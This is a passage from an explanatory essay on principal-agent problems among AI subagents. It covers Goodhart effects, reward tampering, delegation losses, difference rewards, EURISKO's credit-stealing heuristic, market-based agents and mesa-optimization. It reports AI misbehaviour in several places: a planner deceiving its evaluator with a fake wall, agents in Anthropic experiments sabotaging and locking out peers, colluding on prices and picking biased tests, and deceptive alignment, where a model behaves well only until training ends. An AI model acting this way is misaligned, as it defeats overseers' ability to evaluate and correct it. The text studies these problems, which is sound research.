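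The adversarial form requires a part with a goal of its own. If the house-builder gives extra computing time to parts that report being nearly finished, a part that wants computing time will report for as long as it can that it is nearly finished. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish parts that already had a different goal from parts that got one from the principal's reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

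Demski and Garrabrant expect the four forms to appear roughly in order as optimization gets stronger, with the causal form before the extremal one and the adversarial form last. A house-builder whose evaluator has worked so far may therefore fail in a new way when its planner improves.

### A planner that fools its own beliefs

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent with two parts. One part forms beliefs, and its only goal is accuracy. The other part plans, and it relies on those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the planner becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, changing the beliefs may be easier for it than changing the world.

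Suppose the belief-forming part watches the building site through a camera and estimates progress, and the planner's score is that estimate. A real wall takes 10 hours to build and adds 10 points, or 1 point per hour. The planner could instead spend an hour hanging a sheet painted like a wall in front of the camera. If the belief-forming part mistakes the sheet for a wall, the planner also gets 10 points; otherwise it gets none. If the sheet works with probability p, it earns an average of 10p points per hour, so the planner expects a higher score from the sheet than from building when p is above 0.1.

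The designer could add a punishment of, say, 90 points for each sheet that the belief-forming part detects. A sheet then earns 10p − 90(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.91. This would keep the planner honest while it was a mediocre painter, but it would go back to painting once it could succeed 92 percent of the time. Its honest behavior until then would give the designer no warning.

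Demski and Garrabrant concede that real agents are unlikely to divide so neatly into two parts with separate goals. The example is meant to show why a design should not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Garrabrant (2018) calls this property robustness to relative scale in *Robustness to Scale*. In Garrabrant's own example, one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester gets much better and the checker doesn't, the suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

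Some readers of Garrabrant's post doubted that this is a serious worry. One commenter wrote that developers often have strong evidence about how capable the parts are, and that the commenter's own scheme needed only the weak assumption that a model doesn't improve much from one training update to the next. Another replied that the two jobs may be different enough for the same training to improve a model faster at one than at the other. The reply seems right, because even when the same model suggests and checks plans, it may be better at hiding flaws than at finding them. A developer would therefore have to measure both abilities.

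### Judging a plan by the current goal

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 to remove the planner's reason to cheat, so that the evaluator would not have to outsmart it. Suppose the house-builder's evaluator gives 100 points for a finished house and 0 for an empty lot. The house-builder can either build the house or rewrite the evaluator to always return 1,000. An agent that maximizes the score it will receive rewrites the evaluator. Dewey's agent, which he called an observation-utility maximizer, predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current evaluator. Rewriting the evaluator would leave the lot empty, which the current evaluator scores at 0, so the agent builds the house.

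*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces the same idea to work by Schmidhuber in 2007 and expresses it as a small change to the sum the agent maximizes. Let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the score of the world's state at time t according to the evaluator's settings at that time. A standard agent maximizes the sum of these scores over future times. The modified agent, choosing at time k, maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state using the evaluator's settings at time k. Changing the later settings no longer raises the total directly.

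Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to do anything to its evaluator except preserve it, but only under three assumptions. The evaluator must not affect the world directly, must carry no information about how the world will develop, and must score states of the world rather than later versions of itself. These assumptions can easily fail. For example, if other agents can read the house-builder's evaluator, the house-builder might rewrite it to look like a more cooperative partner.

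Preserving the evaluator is also a problem if the evaluator is wrong. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a user wants an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area on a small grid, but the agent's evaluator initially rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the evaluator, and the agent can also change the evaluator's settings itself. An ordinary reward maximizer changes them to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current evaluator, and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks.

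They also describe a version that plans as though its current goal would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. But it may carry rocks to the goal area only to remove them after the correction. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the evaluator from accidents or to let the user change it.

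Dewey's remedy may not stop the painted sheet either. If the evaluator scores predicted camera images, the planner will correctly predict an image of a wall, and the current evaluator will score it highly. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to score the predicted wall itself. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the evaluator's inputs as a separate problem from tampering with the evaluator.

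Someone also still has to specify the goal. Dewey suggested that the agent could learn it over time, starting from a range of possible utility functions. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post about this proposal, points out that such a learner must judge an action by the utility function it will have afterward. The post argues that this doesn't bring back the original problem, although it seems to, because the agent's initial assumptions fix which observations may change its utility function. But the agent may still influence what there is to observe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. An agent that had learned to satisfy people might hand it out, since people who want only the drug would be easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when certain agents have this kind of motive and gives an example of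 an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

Delegation makes Dewey's remedy harder to use. To apply it to the stair-builder, the house-builder would have to run each of the stair-builder's plans through its own evaluator, which requires predicting how the whole house will turn out. If the house-builder makes these predictions, delegating saves it much less work. If the stair-builder makes them, the house-builder is again trusting the stair-builder's reports.

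### Agency loss without conflicting goals

In the cases so far, the principal has been worse off because its subagents wanted something different. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem between people.

The gold mine example shows why conflicting goals may not be enough to cause the problem. If the principal can see the subagent's effort, it pays 30 and gets the best possible result, even though the subagent still dislikes effort. However, this requires a contract that the subagent accepts and the principal can enforce. LaCroix does not extend the claim to AI systems, because their designers can never specify a goal completely, and accepts that a badly specified goal can be enough to cause the problem there. In the example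 of the robot with two doors, the subagent had no hidden information and still took the wrong door. Conflicting goals are therefore harmless only if the principal knows enough to correct for them and is able to do so.

Researchers disagree about whether unequal information can cause problems when incentives don't conflict. Rauba and colleagues write that unequal information alone is not a problem if incentives are fully aligned and reports are truthful. LaCroix holds that it can cause problems even between parties with identical incentives. Truthful reports may not be enough, since a subagent can leave out something important without meaning to deceive.

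*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on this from a setting with no obvious motive for deception. The researchers asked four language models from 2025 for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator (an agent that splits a task and assigns the pieces) had to send each question to an executor, which searched and returned only its final answer. The same model played both roles.

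On facts from before the models' training data ended, the single agent and the delegating system both averaged 77 percent accuracy. On more recent facts, the single agent scored 75 percent and the delegating system 66 percent. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth fell from 89 percent to 35 percent when it delegated. Delegation helped in 10 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period and hurt in 21.

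Some of the lost accuracy may come from failures that executors didn't report to the orchestrator. In one case, the orchestrator told an executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The executor didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. When a page blocked access, single agents got about 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent for the delegating system. The comparison is imperfect because these were not necessarily the same items, and Stojanovska and colleagues say only that the loss of visible errors "may contribute" to the lower accuracy.

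Other errors arose when the orchestrator relayed the question to the executor. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into working out the principal's goal, conveying it and turning it into action, and a mistake at any step can cause a loss. In one case, a user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, came out. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its executor about a song of the same name, and the executor correctly answered 2015. This could be called a conflict of goals, since the executor was answering a different question from the user's, but in the World Bank case the orchestrator and the executor were looking for the same number. So LaCroix seems to be right that agency loss can occur without conflicting goals, though the experiment does not show how much of the loss arose this way.

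Telling the executors to report pages they couldn't open had mixed results on the recent growth figures. With forced delegation, GPT-5 improved from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the 89 percent it achieved alone, while the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73 to 64 percent. The orchestrator could instead read the full record of each executor's searches, but it would then lose the main benefit of delegating them, keeping all that text out of its own limited context.

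## Competition between parallel processes

A principal that runs several subagents at once can end up worse off even if each does its own task well and reports honestly. Suppose ten processes each have a queue of jobs and can use either a fast server or a slow one. A process on the fast server finishes 10 − n jobs a minute, where n is the number of processes using that server. A process on the slow server always finishes 1 job a minute. Each process tries to finish as many of its own jobs as it can, while the principal wants the most jobs finished in total.

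Suppose ten processes start on a slow server, where each finishes 1 job a minute, and move one at a time to a fast server if they gain by it. With n processes on the fast server, each of them finishes 10 − n jobs a minute. The first to move finishes 9 jobs, and the eighth still gains because it finishes 2. A ninth would finish 1 job on either server, so it stays. Eight processes then finish 2 jobs each and two finish 1 each, for a total of 18. For any n, the total is n(10 − n) + (10 − n), which equals (n + 1)(10 − n) and reaches its maximum of 30 when n is 4 or 5.

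The eighth process gains 1 job by moving, but each of the seven processes already there loses 1, so the total falls by 6, from 24 to 18. This is a small tragedy of the commons, in which users overuse a shared resource because most of the harm falls on others.

Ten copies of the same program could do even worse. If they all follow the same fixed rule and see the same information, they may all choose the fast server, where none of them will finish anything. If they all react to the crowding, they will move to the slow server together, and then perhaps move back. They would do much better by choosing at random. If each picks the fast server with probability 4/9, the total averages 27.8.

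Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic connects such failures to the similarity of agents built on the same model. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name.

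### Rewarding each process for its effect on the total

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). Each process's reward is the system's total utility minus what that total would be without the process. This is now often called a difference reward. They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

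A process that shares the fast server with n − 1 others finishes 10 − n jobs itself and reduces the output of each of the others by 1 job. Its difference reward is (10 − n) − (n − 1) = 11 − 2n. A process on the slow server delays nobody, so its reward is 1. The first four processes to move to the fast server get 9, 7, 5 and 3 as they arrive, so they all gain by moving. A fifth would get 1 on either server, and a sixth would get −1 on the fast one. The processes therefore settle with 4 or 5 on the fast server, and the total is 30 jobs either way.

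Wolpert and Tumer call a set of rewards "factored" if no process can raise its own reward by a change that lowers the total. The original rewards in the example are not factored, since the eighth process gained by moving while the total fell. Difference rewards are always factored, because the total without a process is the same whatever that process does. When the process changes what it does, its reward therefore changes by the same amount as the total.

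The principal could also reward every process with the total. This reward is factored too, but it is hard to learn from. Suppose the principal runs 100 groups of ten processes, each group with its own pair of servers, and the processes learn by trial and error. If a sixth process leaves a fast server, its group's total rises by 2, from 28 to 30. But if the totals of the other 99 groups each vary at random between 28 and 30, their sum has a standard deviation of about 10, so the process can hardly tell whether leaving helped. The difference reward leaves out the other groups and also requires less communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that rewarding every router in a large network with the total would require telling each one the whole network's throughput at every step, whereas a process in our example needs to know only how many others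 share its server.

The principal could also subtract the total that would result if the process used the slow server, rather than the total if the process were absent. The rewards would then be 10 − 2n on the fast server and 0 on the slow one, which lead to the same choices. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a version that compares a process's action with the average over its possible actions. This gives an even clearer signal but is harder to calculate.

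All these versions require the principal to know what the total would have been if one process had acted differently, which it cannot observe. To calculate this, it needs to know how the total depends on what each process does and which parts of the system each process affects. It doesn't have to predict how the other nine would have responded, because the calculation holds their choices fixed. Its estimate also doesn't need to be exact. If the principal believes that each user of the fast server reduces each other user's output by only half a job, six processes will settle there, and the total will be 28.

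When a team of language-model agents writes a report together, nobody has a formula for how good the report would be without one of them. To find out, the principal would have to run the task again without that agent, much as Shen and colleagues trained their supervisor by comparing runs with and without its interventions.

Factored rewards also don't guarantee the best result. Suppose two processes exchange files and can each use an old format or a new one. The total is 1 if both use the old format, 3 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If both start with the old format, either one would lower the total and its own reward by switching alone, so they could stay with the old format indefinitely.

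### Taking credit for other processes' work

In the server example, the principal knows which process finished each job, but in a program whose parts build on one another's work, the parts may also compete for credit. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976, discovered new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. It gave each one a number called its Worth and recorded who or what had created it. In a naval war game, it lowered the Worth of an energy gun from 500 to 100, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. A heuristic could receive a high Worth by helping to make valuable discoveries.

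H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that his team was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. When they watched it run, they found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Another faulty heuristic was a rule to delete all heuristics the machine had created, on the grounds that they were terrible. EURISKO happened to delete this heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

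Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, argue that the protected-code solution limits a system's ability to improve. EURISKO used its ratings to allocate computing time, so any heuristic that could assign high ratings could also create a claim on that time out of nothing. To stop this, a designer would have to protect every heuristic that rates others, which would prevent those heuristics from improving. Forbidding heuristics to reward themselves would not be enough, because a heuristic could evolve a way to pass some of its computing time back to whichever heuristic rated it highly, increasing that rater's influence.

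Miller and Drexler propose making the heuristics pay each other in a currency that they cannot create. Suppose two useless heuristics have 100 units each and keep paying each other 10 units for worthless services, while each also pays 1 unit per round for computing time. The payments between them cancel out, so the pair loses 2 units per round and runs out of money after 100 rounds. It can survive only if it receives payments from outside. A useful heuristic might pay it by mistake, but Miller and Drexler expect competition to eliminate most such mistakes.

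John Holland's classifier systems already used payments of this kind, though less strictly. In a classifier system, many simple rules respond to messages by posting new ones. In Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), a rule must bid part of its "strength" for the right to post a message. If it wins, it pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and it earns strength back when its own message triggers another rule. When the system succeeds at its task, the environment pays the rules active at that moment. Over many repetitions, the payments reach the earlier rules that led to the success.

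Holland considered whether a rule could "parasitize" another by posting the message that triggers it without doing the preparation it needs. Suppose each rule gives up 10 units of strength to act and receives 12 if the next rule acts. A rule that does the preparation makes the next rule act every time and gains 2. If a parasite posts the message instead, the next rule may act only half the time, when the situation happens to be suitable anyway. The parasite then receives 6 on average, a net loss of 4, and eventually becomes too weak to compete.

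Holland left aside what happens when a parasite and a useful rule are active together. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the next rule divides its payment equally between them. Suppose each bids 10. If the next rule pays 12, each receives 6 and loses 4, and the useful rule goes broke along with the parasite. If the next rule pays 24, each gains 2 and the parasite survives.

The environment's reward causes a similar problem, because all the rules active at the time share it equally. Suppose three rules share a reward of 60. A fourth rule that becomes active at the right moment gets 15 if it does nothing else. Even if its action reduces the total reward to 40, it still gets 10, more than it would get by staying inactive.

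### Property and payment inside a program

Eric Baum designed the Hayek system (1999) to close these loopholes. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) states its principles: everything has an owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. The agents are small computer programs that bid at each step for ownership of the whole world they are working on. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts on the world, collects any resulting reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

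Suppose the world pays 100 for a finished house. A mason buys an empty lot for 40, builds the walls and sells the lot to a roofer for 70, who adds a roof and collects 100. Each makes 30. An agent with H59's strategy would have to buy the lot before it could claim any credit. If it outbid the roofer at 71, did nothing and sold the lot to the roofer for 70, it would lose 1. If it knocked a hole in a wall first, the roofer would offer less and the agent would lose more. As long as other agents bid sensibly, a new agent can therefore make money only by increasing the total the world pays the group.

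Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. It received a reward only for a complete copy. Each agent in Hayek paid a small tax on its computation, and the system removed agents that lost their initial capital. Starting from random programs, Hayek learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed at most 8.

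Changing the rules made performance break down. If agents had any way to create money, they learned to exploit it instead of solving the puzzle. If the tax took money out of the system too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents. In other runs, a higher bid only made an agent more likely to win, so outbidding everyone no longer guaranteed that an owner would keep the world. Those runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even when the agents could look up how many blocks were already correct. These results are good evidence that the rules themselves mattered, at least in this kind of puzzle.

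Later work made the theory more precise. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a 2020 version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that the agents together follow the best possible policy at a market equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own strategy.

However, Hayek avoids conflicts over the shared world by letting only one agent act on it at a time, so the ten processes in the server example would have to take turns. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into separate goods so that many agents can own and change different parts at once. A simple auction then no longer works, because the value of one good to an agent may depend on which others it gets, just as a mason wants bricks more if it also has mortar. Finding prices at which all the trades fit together is often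 computationally intractable, and they assume that some method for finding them exists. It is also unclear how to divide a world that the agents can only partly observe.

Qi, Qu and colleagues apply the idea to language models in *Economy of Minds* (2026), where agents bid for control and pay each other without a central orchestrator. They tested the system in areas including mathematics, finance, scientific research and computer hardware design, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

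Language models bidding in a market may collude, a problem that Baum's simple programs did not have. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. If roofers agreed to bid only 45 for a lot with walls, a mason that had paid 40 for it would earn 5 instead of 30. The mason might then go broke paying for its own computation, although its work was as valuable as before.

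### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Developers of language-model agents face the same problem of assigning credit when they train a team. If a team of one orchestrator and twenty subagents gives a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or a single subagent may have made a mistake. Even if the answer is right, some subagents may have done poor work.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes one way to avoid this problem. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were copies of earlier versions of the model with frozen parameters, and the training treated their answers as observations, like web search results. A frozen subagent cannot learn to claim credit for others' work, as H59 did, but it also cannot learn to give the orchestrator more useful answers.

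The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for creating subagents, to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and so never learns when delegation would help.

This bonus was vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If a subagent were worth 1 point and a correct answer 10, an orchestrator could earn more by creating 20 subagents with nothing useful to do than by answering correctly. Moonshot calls this strategy "spurious parallelism". To discourage it, Moonshot added r_finish, a reward for completed subtasks. An orchestrator might still collect both bonuses by handing out many trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality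 of the result counted.

Moonshot also limited how long a task could take in a way that gives the orchestrator no advantage from starting useless subagents. The limit counts "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. For example, if an orchestrator takes 1 step to start three subagents that need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the count is 41. Adding a fourth subagent with a trivial job would leave the count at 41. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 20 steps would reduce it to 21 without changing the total amount of work.

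On tasks that required a wide search for information, the trained swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which also penalizes wrong ones, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. These results show that the whole arrangement can beat a single agent, but not how much each part of the reward contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case it found of a trained orchestrator, but adds that Moonshot has not published enough for others to reproduce the training.

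### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents that work on the same code can obstruct each other even when they share a goal. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code respectively, but incorporated few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents incorporated most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files, which is an informal version of Baum's property rights. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed a high proportion of their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

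In another experiment, published in August 2026, Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals. Three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine. Each was told to use a different new programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

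All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, in some cases by locking other agents out or disguising what they were doing. Anthropic classified how each run ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. The rest ended without a resolution.

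With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene.

Even the more capable agents, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the final outcomes understate how much force they used. Anthropic suggests that agents cooperate better when they consider what the others are trying to do, and it attributes the repeated escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to do this.

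Behavior that Anthropic had seen in real deployments inspired the test, but Anthropic designed the conflict, so these figures don't show how often agents fight in ordinary use. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Giving one agent ownership of the program, as Hayek would, could have prevented much of the fighting, but it would not have shown which language to use. Difference rewards could have helped only if all three agents had shared a single measure of success.

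In several runs, Mythos 5 agents found such a measure themselves and held a tournament to see which language made the program perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust, and the losing agents accepted the result and gave up on their own instructions. A principal who only wanted a faster program might be happy with this. But a user who needed one of the other languages, perhaps because nobody on their staff knew Rust, would not have gotten it because of a contest they never agreed to.

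## Search that produces optimizers with their own objectives

Anthropic knew which programming language it had assigned to each of its three conflicting agents, but a principal that finds its helper by trial and error may have no record of the helper's objective. Suppose the house-builder cannot write a program that plans stairs. It tests a million candidate programs on 1,000 old house plans and keeps the one whose stairs score best. A program that stored 1,000 good staircases would pass, but it would be long and useless for the next house. A shorter program can do as well by generating many staircases for each house it receives, scoring them and returning the best. The house-builder's search has then found a program that runs its own search, with its own scoring rule.

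The house-builder scores stairs by how well they will suit the family over the years. Suppose one planning program takes a minute to estimate this score for a design. With an hour per house, it can compare 60 designs. A second program scores each design by its floor area, which takes a thousandth of a second, so it can compare 3.6 million in the same hour. If the families in the 1,000 houses were all young and fit, the most compact legal staircase may nearly always have been the best one. The second program then wins the test, and later puts a steep, narrow staircase in the home of a couple in their eighties.

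*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the usual terms for this. The house-builder's search is the base optimizer, and the family's comfort is its base objective. The program it finds is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and floor area is its mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what the programmers want.

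Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Since the definition concerns internal structure, behavior alone cannot show whether a system meets it. They also caution that the mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself, not a small agent hidden inside it. The developers are therefore the principal, and the whole network is the subagent.

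### When a search favors an optimizer

Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search for a good player has no need to find one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show when planning becomes worthwhile. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N kinds of task that each need a completely different policy. If the learned program does x bits of searching by itself on each task, training must spend f(x) bits on building that ability and can divide only the remainder among the N kinds of task. Each task therefore receives

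(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With one kind of task, training alone provides 1,000 bits, while a program that does 100 bits of its own searching uses up the whole training budget and provides only 100. With 100 kinds of task, training alone provides 10 bits for each, and the searching program still provides 100. The searching program pulls ahead once there are more than 10 kinds of task. The model assumes, among other things, that a search procedure costs the same to build however varied the tasks are.

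Pressure toward short programs has a similar effect. A method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, so training on a single maze could produce a general maze-solver. Hubinger and colleagues also expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in large models, in models that can store intermediate results, and in tasks that involve predicting people. A system that models human planning may reuse the same machinery to make its own plans. Most training improves a network in small steps, so the optimizer must also be reachable through a series of versions in which nearly every one improves on the one before. Today's language models are large, write out intermediate reasoning, learn from human text and train on very varied tasks, so they meet most of these conditions.

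Limits on running time, by contrast, make mesa-optimizers less likely, because they favor programs that follow rules already worked out during training. But among programs that search, a time limit favors those with objectives that are quick to compute, like the floor-area rule. A developer who limits running time may therefore get fewer mesa-optimizers, with a larger share of them misaligned.

### Objectives that agree only in training

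A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in new situations too, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate several kinds of pseudo-alignment with cleaning robots. One robot maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, and cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Both are examples of proxy alignment, in which the robot pursues something that was correlated with clean floors during training.

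In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and ends up with a slightly different one. In suboptimality alignment, a misaligned optimizer behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of matter in existence may clean a room because it believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It will stop cleaning once it learns that this is false.

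Training may be unable to distinguish between objectives that produce the same behavior. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A program that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can, so a search that selects programs only by their behavior has no basis for favoring either. The outcome may then depend on where training began. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* suggests that when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, reinforcement learning can exaggerate whichever one the model started with.

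The natural remedy is to train on cases where the objectives call for different actions, such as a lamp with a broken button. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this gets exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. If the base objective takes 20 bits to write down, about a million shorter objectives could compete with it, and at 30 bits there are about a billion. But one well-chosen case can eliminate many alternatives at once. If each new case ruled out half of those remaining, 30 cases would be enough to narrow a billion alternatives down to about one. The harder part is thinking of cases that each rule out so many.

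### Evolution and human drives

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, but people mostly want things like food, company and sex. In the environment where these drives evolved, satisfying them usually led to surviving children, but people today can satisfy them and decide not to have any. Acting on these drives also took much less reasoning than acting on evolution's objective would have. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child that cared only about its genes, which would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

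This shows that a search can produce optimizers with objectives other than the one it selected for, but it is weak evidence about how often training will do so. Early humans had no way to find out that genes existed, so they would have needed an inborn model of genetics to aim at spreading them. A language model, however, can read about how developers train and grade it. Evolution also had to specify the brain through DNA, a narrow channel that favors compact, general procedures, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters directly. And evolution had no overseer who could add new cases when the drives stopped helping to spread genes. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

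A network with access to information about its own training can more easily adopt the base objective, but it can also more easily learn what that objective is without adopting it.

### The argument for a deceptive optimizer

A mesa-optimizer that knows what behavior training rewards might behave that way only until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and regard it as a case of adversarial Goodhart. In their example, a robot crosses a small grid five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training covers only the first two runs, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training changes it into a robot that wants A. Going to B in the first run would therefore get the robot there only once, while going to A in both training runs would let it reach B in the remaining three. A robot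 that knows these rules behaves perfectly throughout training.

This can happen only if training produces an optimizer with the wrong objective. The conditions above make that plausible, but a network could instead be a large collection of learned habits that serve no single objective.

The argument also requires the optimizer to care about what happens after its parameters change, and this seems to be its least well supported part. A robot that wanted to reach B only in the current run would go there immediately, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear when training would encourage longer-lasting objectives, since each episode is often scored separately. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, which would give it no reason to wait either. Developers now train models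 on longer tasks, which reward planning further ahead, but even a very long task gives a model no direct reason to care about the next one.

The optimizer must also know that training is selecting it for something, and roughly what. The objection that no system understands its situation this well was reasonable in 2019 but is much weaker now. OpenAI reports that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that their awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. Developers could try to keep such information from a model, but a model needs to know a lot about the world to do useful work in it.

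The optimizer must expect the threat of modification to end. It could hardly learn this by trial and error, because the threat is always present during training, so it would have to infer that the threat will end or suspect so from the start. A slight suspicion could be enough for the robot on the grid. If it goes to A twice and training continues, it can still go to B once in the third run, so it has lost nothing by waiting. This assumes nothing else changes its objective in the meantime. If each update had a 1 percent chance of overwriting the objective, a robot that waited through 1,000 updates would have only about a 0.004 percent chance of keeping it.

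Finally, training must leave the hidden objective unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it might, because once an optimizer behaves perfectly, its objective no longer affects its score. They also consider deception more likely than real alignment, because many objectives besides the correct one fit the training data. But the number of objectives is weak evidence without some idea of how likely training is to reach each of them. Far more networks label a set of training photos correctly and fail on new photos than succeed on both, yet training regularly finds networks that succeed on both. A deceptive network also has to keep checking whether it is safe to defect, so any pressure toward speed or simplicity would favor a network that skips this step.

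### How long a principal would have to watch

A house-builder that worries about a deceptive stair-planner might test it for a while before trusting it. But if the planner could be any program, the house-builder can't calculate how long the test should last. For example, a program could design good stairs while it runs an unrelated calculation in the background, then design dangerous ones as soon as the calculation finishes. To trust this program, the house-builder would have to know that the calculation never finishes.

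The Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run and still stop. For a simple kind of idealized computer, the Turing machine, the record is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 steps with five. One six-state machine stops only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. Radó proved that the function eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate. A rule giving a safe trial length for every size of program would have to allow for all these background calculations, so it would grow at least about as fast, and no computer could calculate it either.

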